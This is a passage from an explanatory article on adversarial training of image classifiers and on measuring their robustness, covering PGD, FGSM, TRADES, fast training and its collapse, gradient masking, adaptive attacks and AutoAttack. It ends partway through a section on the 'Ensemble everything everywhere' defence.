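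$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L\big(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ is the projection, which returns a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that means clipping each entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a colour value that has already moved by 7 and takes a step of 2 would reach 9, and the projection puts it back at 8. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

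For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8, seven steps and a step size of 2. Seven steps can move a colour value by 14, almost the full width of the box, so the search can cross most of the box wherever it starts. They ran the attack only once per picture at each training step, because the picture gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

A search of this kind could easily get stuck on a minor peak in the loss. To see how often this happened, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will not find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. They could not rule out isolated higher peaks, but the many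 random restarts found none.

### One training iteration

The developer repeats the following steps for each batch of pictures.

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, this included random crops and mirror images.
2. Freeze the weights and give each picture a random starting change within the budget.
3. Calculate the input gradient, take a step along its sign and project back into the budget. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
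4. Freeze the altered pictures and calculate the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
5. Take one gradient descent step on the weights and throw the altered pictures away.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training mainly because seven attack steps and one weight update require eight gradient calculations instead of one.

For example, suppose a model with two inputs computes the score $z = w \cdot x$, with weights $w = (1, -2)$, and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The input is $x = (0.5, 0.1)$, its true class is +1, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The clean score is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so the prediction is correct. The logistic loss for class +1, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, is 0.554.

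To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, both by 0.15. The attacked input is $(0.35, 0.25)$ and its score is $0.35 - 0.5 = -0.15$. The prediction is now wrong, and the loss rose to 0.771. The score fell by 0.45, which equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the size of the drop for any linear model under this attack. One gradient step finds the exact worst change here because the input gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere.

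Now the developer updates the weights on the attacked input. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{z}} \, (x + \delta) = -0.537 \times (0.35, 0.25) \approx (-0.188, -0.134).$$

Subtracting it with a step size of 1 gives new weights of about $(1.188, -1.866)$ and raises the clean score to 0.407. The attack can still lower this score by $0.15 \times (1.188 + 1.866) \approx 0.458$, which leaves a worst-case score of about −0.05. The model is still wrong under attack, but by less than before. A second round of attack and update raises the worst-case score to about 0.04, so the attack no longer works on this input.

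An ordinary step on the clean input would have raised the clean score slightly more, to 0.411, but the worst-case score only to −0.065. The clean step increases the size of the weights, $\|w\|_1$, from 3 to 3.17, while the adversarial step increases it only to 3.05, so the attacker can't lower the score as much after the adversarial step.

### Why the gradient at the worst point is a sensible update

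In step 4 the developer treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights and shifts when they move. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies this in the simplest case. Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss. If the loss is smooth in the weights and there is only one worst change $\delta^*$, then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

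Intuitively, $\delta^*$ is like the top of a hill, where the ground is level, so a small shift in $\delta^*$ hardly changes the loss. In the two-input example, the worst change is in a corner of the box, and a small update of the weights doesn't move it at all.

Two of the theorem's conditions fail in practice. Most networks have kinks where the loss is not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, although adversarial training still works well against the kind of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks are too rare to matter. They also pointed out that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least reduces the worst loss in that region. In their experiments, the adversarial loss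 on the training pictures fell steadily.

A subtler problem arises when several changes to the input produce the same worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false at any learning rate. Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives a counterexample. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every value of $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and the update moves $\theta$ below zero, where the worst-case loss is higher.

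No update could have helped at that point, because zero is already the minimum, but ties can also lead to a bad update when a better one exists. Suppose two changes tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. Moving the weights along $(-1, 0)$ lowers the loss for the first change but raises it for the second, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving along $(-0.2, -1)$ lowers both. The correct form of Danskin's theorem takes the maximum over all the tied changes, which a developer who knows only one of them cannot calculate.

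Near-ties seem to be common. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points find clearly different changes to the input with similar losses, which matches what Mądry's group saw. Latorre and colleagues designed a method that combines several harmful changes into an update direction that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster in early training and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with the usual ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Nobody has shown that the flaw in the proof does much harm in ordinary use.

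Alternating between attack and update is also not guaranteed to converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it can fail to converge even for a linear classifier if each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move. The same game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

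### Does the attack maximise the right quantity?

An attacker wants the network to give a wrong label, but PGD in its usual form maximises cross-entropy, which is only a proxy for that goal. Cevher's lecture illustrates the difference with four classes, the first of which is correct. One change to the input gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the network makes an error. Another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network is still right. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.71 for the first change and 1.35 for the second, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the second, even though it doesn't cause an error.

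Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame such problems on the min-max formula, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In their alternative, the attacker searches separately for each wrong label, looking for the change to the picture that raises that label's score furthest above the correct label's score. It keeps the change that produces the largest gap, and the developer trains the model on the changed picture with cross-entropy as before. With ten classes, this means nine searches per picture.

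Cevher compares the new method with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps in training. Against APGD, an automated version of PGD, the best network from each training run reached 44.3% accuracy with the new method and 44.4% with PGD. Clean accuracy was 85.4% with the new method and 83.7% with PGD. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 44.1% with the new method and 42.6% with PGD. The new method therefore improved clean accuracy and lost less robustness late in training, but it did not raise peak robust accuracy.

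### One-step training and label leaking

Early adversarial training on large data sets used one-step attacks because they need little computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on batches of 32 pictures. They attacked 16 pictures in each batch, weighting these by 0.3 in the loss, and left the other 16 clean. They also drew a new $\varepsilon$ for each picture, up to 16 brightness steps, because a network trained at one fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only at that value.

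Their main training attack took one step towards the label the network rated least likely. Against the same kind of attack, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, this training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. They also tried training on changes of the same form as FGSM's but with each sign drawn at random, which gave no protection at a budget of 8. After a shorter run, that network scored 35.0% against FGSM, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training and 76.2% for training on the least-likely-label attack.

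The gains almost disappeared against attacks with more steps. When the attacker repeatedly adjusted the input towards the least likely label, the adversarially trained network was 3.0% accurate and the ordinary one 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this didn't help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

A network trained on FGSM examples classified 88.7% of pictures correctly under FGSM attack at a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of clean pictures. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to calculate its gradient and alters the picture in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label, and with multi-step attacks, whose changes are harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise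 against measuring robustness with FGSM, and suggest using the network's own prediction instead of the true label to calculate the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The choice of training attack mattered a lot in their results for a wide residual network.

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
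| Clean pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network looks almost perfect when tested only with FGSM. The PGD-trained network does much worse on that test, but it is the only one with real resistance. PGD training also needs a large enough network. Very small networks trained this way assigned every picture to the same class, although they could learn the task from clean pictures. This may partly explain why multi-step training had failed for Kurakin's group on the harder ImageNet task.

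### Training on attacks against other networks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues made the training examples by attacking other, similar networks. The network being trained therefore cannot weaken the attack by distorting its own gradients, which is a form of gradient masking. The method defends against black-box attackers who build their attacks on a substitute network. Mądry and colleagues write that it does not stop a white-box attacker, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

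A network can resist attackers who cannot see it much better than those who can. In a test by Mądry's group, a wide FGSM-trained network correctly classified 56.5% of PGD examples from an independently trained ordinary network, but none of the PGD examples calculated from its own gradients. One-step examples also carry over between networks more easily than multi-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled another copy, compared with 13% for their strongest multi-step attack. Protection against one-step attacks is therefore of some use against an attacker who cannot see the network, even if it fails completely against one who can.

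### Fast training and its sudden collapse

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that one-step training with FGSM works with a small change, after a few years in which the consensus was that it did not. They started from a random point in the box, took one step of 10/255, and clipped the result to a budget of 8/255. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 this way and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

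| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Change left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. They concluded that a defender doesn't need a strong attack during training, only during testing. The table supports a weaker claim, since robust accuracy was still more than four points higher when training used seven-step PGD.

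The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy rises normally for a while, then falls to zero within a single epoch (one pass through the training set), even on the training pictures. Meanwhile, accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network fails when it is trained only on changes at the corners of the box, where each colour value has moved by the full budget. Plain FGSM produces only such changes, apart from entries with a zero gradient. A step of 16/255 does too, because it carries every value to its limit from any starting point.

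Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested and rejected that explanation. They ran ten-step PGD training but moved every final change to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so moving changes to a corner does no harm if the attack picks the right one.

They proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the changes shorter. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 and clipping typically gives a change with the same $\ell_2$ length as plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. A shorter change stays closer to the region where the straight-slope approximation holds. They tested this by training with FGSM from zero and a step of 7/255. Keeping the best network from before any collapse, they got 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4%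 with the full FGSM step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also followed one collapse in detail. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss surface around each picture changed shape at the same time, which they measured with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the clean picture and the input gradient at a random point in the box. It is 1 if the loss is a straight slope and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. FGSM's single gradient then gave no useful information about the rest of the box, so the developer was training on nearly harmless changes.

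The collapse happened even in a network with one layer of four filters, which are small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the picture. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

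A random start only postpones the problem. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to zero again at 10/255. Longer training can also cause the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead explains the random start as helping the network recover from a collapse. In its experiment, training used FGSM without a random start, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas Wong's method failed after about 15,000 batches. In both accounts, randomness itself is not essential. They differ on whether it mainly prevents collapses or mainly repairs them, and it could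 do both.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists later remedies, including learned starting points, starting points based on changes from earlier epochs, and larger changes without the projection, but says these methods still do not adequately explain the collapse. Multi-step training is safer, but two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger budgets.

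### TRADES: separate terms for accuracy and stability

Mądry's objective counts only the loss on attacked pictures. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has one term for accuracy on clean pictures and another for stability under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

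Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are equal.

The weight $\beta$ controls how heavily the formula penalizes instability. At $\beta = 0$, the formula is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, training increasingly favors giving the same answer throughout the box, even if that answer is less accurate on the clean picture. In the extreme, a network that gives the same probabilities for every picture has a stability penalty of zero but is useless. The developer therefore uses $\beta$ to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

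In the two-input example, the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.574 on the clean input and 0.463 on the attacked one, and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.025. With $\beta = 1$, the TRADES loss is 0.554 + 0.025 = 0.579, most of which comes from the classification loss on the clean input. With $\beta = 6$, a common setting, the total is about 0.705.

The stability term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any change in the prediction. If the attacker in the example pushed the score up by 0.45 instead of down, the model would become more confident in the right answer, but the divergence would still be about 0.024. The search also has to start slightly away from the clean picture. At the clean picture, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve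 Robustness*, ran this search for ten steps, starting with large steps and finishing with ones a tenth of the size.

TRADES is not always the better choice. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 comparison, it reached 81.6% accuracy on clean images and 43.3% under the APGD attack, both slightly below PGD training. Rebuffi and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues' finding that Mądry's method gives similar improvements if the developer stops training at the right time.

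### What has changed by 2026

Work from 2026 keeps the inner search and the outer update but changes how strongly to attack each picture and which label to train on. PGD training and TRADES are still the standard baselines.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) question in *Robust Alignment* whether every picture needs the full budget. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and picked out the pictures it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget could make it misclassify. Cutting the changes for these borderline pictures to a tenth of the budget, or to zero, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. The same cut for the other pictures badly damaged robustness. This goes against some earlier methods, which gave borderline pictures more weight.

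The method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for borderline pictures and adds a consistency term. The developer makes two randomly augmented copies of a picture, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. The consistency term trains the network to make its prediction for this blend match its predictions for the two copies before the attack, blended in the same proportions.

In adversarial distillation, a robust "teacher" network supplies the training labels as a probability for each class, and a "student" network, often a smaller one, learns to match those probabilities on attacked pictures. A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training pictures that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of the same 18-layer design, using six methods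 and ten random seeds, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The count was 8,979 for a small mobile network and 1,559 for a large network, so the difficulty depends on the student as well as the picture.

If the teacher is confident about a picture the student cannot learn, the student can match the teacher only by memorising irrelevant noise. This leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls late in training. Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network and found the same pattern in experiments on real images. They recommend choosing a teacher that has low confidence on the pictures its student cannot learn, even if another teacher is more robust.

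## How is robustness measured, and why do reported accuracies fall under new attacks?

Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking a model and counting the test images it still labels correctly. The count depends on the attack as well as the model, so a stronger attack can lower it long after publication. Under stronger attacks, several defences that had seemed to protect about half of all test images protected almost none, while standard adversarial training has lost only a few percentage points of accuracy.

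### Attacks give an upper bound, proofs a lower one

The true robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the share of the $n$ test pictures that it labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S \,\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $S$ includes leaving the picture unchanged, so $R$ can never exceed clean accuracy.

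Nobody can calculate $R$ exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. An attack tries only some of the changes, so it can show that a picture fails but not that it is safe. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on $R$. A certificate, such as the certified radius of randomised smoothing, gives a lower bound, because a picture without a proof may still be safe.

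For a few models, the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs nearly meet. One classifier of handwritten digits had a reported robust accuracy of 96.38% at a budget of 0.3. The attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees 93.32%, so the true value lies between these two figures. The gap is usually much wider, because proofs often fail on pictures on which no known attack succeeds.

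Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the researcher counts a picture as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 pictures, and 20 of those pictures are the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 60 pictures, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend this method over quoting the lowest accuracy from any single attack.

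### How much the choice of test pictures matters

The test pictures are a sample, so the measured share also carries a statistical error. For a share $p$ on $n$ pictures, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 70% measured on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 has a 95% margin of sampling error of ±0.9 percentage points. The margin is ±2.8 points on 1,000 pictures, a common choice for slow attacks and for ImageNet, and ±9 points on 100 pictures. A lead of one point on 1,000 pictures is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

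A comparison of two models' accuracy is more precise if both are tested on the same images, because only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly affect the difference. If these make up 4% of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.4 percentage points.

A weak attack always makes a model look more robust than it is. A larger test set reduces sampling error, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy, but it doesn't correct this overestimate.

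### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Athalye and his co-authors identified three forms of gradient masking, which they call obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence causes them.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the encoding gives an attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker can get around this by using the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.

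Defences that use randomness at test time produce stochastic gradients. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. To attack such a model, researchers average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Gradients vanish or explode when the defence puts the input through a very long chain of calculations, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification, had this problem.

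A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any special component, as happened with the FGSM-trained networks that scored 0% against PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models, which had no non-differentiable step such as JPEG compression.

Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
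- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Adversarial examples from another model cut the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original paper left it at 80%.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
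- With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some pictures.

The last sign is the easiest to check by reasoning. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A 2019 paper on a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget, so its attack must have been failing. The paper cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

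Athalye and colleagues say that these signs may not cover every case, so a model that shows none of them may still mask its gradients.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all reported to be robust to white-box attacks but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

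The original tests had left out stronger attacks. The random-resizing paper tried an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, was tested only against a one-step attack. Its accuracy also fell to 0% when the gradient was averaged over ten random draws at each of many steps. The PixelDefend paper described an attack on the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning step with an approximation when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy dropped from 46% to 9%.

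The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The best attack on the PGD training of Mądry's group left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), which was consistent with the original claims. Cascade adversarial training also matched its published claim, which was only 16% accuracy at about half the budget.

Gradient masking can undo the benefit of adversarial training, as it did with thermometer encoding. With adversarial training, the encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. A new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The training examples came from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks.

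### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

The obvious remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, including several that try to detect and reject adversarial examples, and defeated all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

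One defence lost most of its reported accuracy when the original attack was allowed to finish. The defence was a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels, with a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. The original attack took ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three random starts per picture to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

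The defence with error-correcting codes applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that largely cancel mathematically but made the gradient used by attacks numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used a loss that was easier to optimise, which lowered accuracy under attack from 57% to below 20%. Adding more random starts and a separate attack for each wrong label lowered it to below 5%.

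The k-winners-take-all defense deliberately disrupts the gradient that attacks rely on. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which values are kept, so the loss changes in irregular jumps. The gradient describes only the loss between jumps, so an attacker can't use it to find the next drop. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 0.16%.

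ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, was originally evaluated fairly thoroughly, with many restarts of the attack but without averaging the gradient over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 draws reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net had therefore made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding had.

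### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work for each defence. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which they intended as a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting settings. It runs the attacks in turn, each only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed, and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail.

The first attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It is meant to catch defences that look strong because the researcher chose a bad step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

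The second attack uses the same rule for its steps but replaces the cross-entropy loss, which can fail when the network is very confident. A network first gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 3, which gives the top label a probability of about 0.88. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but the other probabilities become so small that a computer in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy then also becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio,

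$$\mathrm{DLR} = - \frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the label with the score of 10 is correct, the value is −2/7 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack applies a slightly modified formula to nine wrong labels, one at a time. On one CIFAR-10 model with badly scaled scores, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.2% under this one.

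The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It still uses gradients but can succeed on some models where PGD fails. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. It was the strongest of the four on handwritten digits.

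Each of the four attacks was weaker than another on at least one model. At its worst, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 points higher than the strongest attack on the same model did. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the DLR attack.

### Which models collapsed and which held

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In nine tests of randomised defences, with gradients averaged over 20 draws, accuracy fell every time, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

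The table collects CIFAR-10 results from the three retests, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Retested by | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.2% |
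| ME-Net | Tramèr and colleagues | 35% | 15% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, a replacement for cross-entropy in training | Croce and Hein | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry's group) | Croce and Hein | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | Croce and Hein | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| One-step training with a random start (Wong's group) | Croce and Hein | 46.1% | 43.2% |

The last three methods lost about three points each. They train on adversarial examples and add nothing that interferes with gradients, so the original PGD tests were already nearly strong enough. The other defences depended on a component that stopped the original attack from working. A network trained with both the Max-Mahalanobis loss and adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 55.0%, which fell to 43.5% under the new attacks, roughly what PGD training achieves by itself.

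Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model is as robust as reported. Wang and Zhang's 2019 variant produced a model with 92.8% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 26.9%. The cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 69.6%, so it would not have revealed the weakness, while the DLR attack lowered accuracy to 29.7%.

### What RobustBench admits

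RobustBench, the public ranking of image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues limit the ranking to models on which they expect that test to be reliable. There are three rules:

1. The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Without them, only black-box attacks or specially built approximations work. The former are usually weaker, and the latter are hard to standardise.
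2. The model must give the same output every time it sees the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them is not always enough. If the prediction varies from run to run, robust accuracy also needs a different definition.
3. The model must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Calculating gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude some legitimate defences. A classifier that votes over random noisy copies of an input breaks the second rule even if its robustness has been proven. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they value a reliable ranking over one open to every method. They say they will relax the rules when reliable standard tests exist.

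The rules miss some cases, so AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This warning was added because of a model that used k-winners-take-all. The model's reported accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

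### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" and claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The network receives several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each predict a label, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then takes one of the highest adjusted scores for each label rather than the average.

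The defence seemed promising because attacks on it produced recognisable images. When an attacker altered a blank picture to make the network classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, and the behaviour suggested that the gradients were informative.

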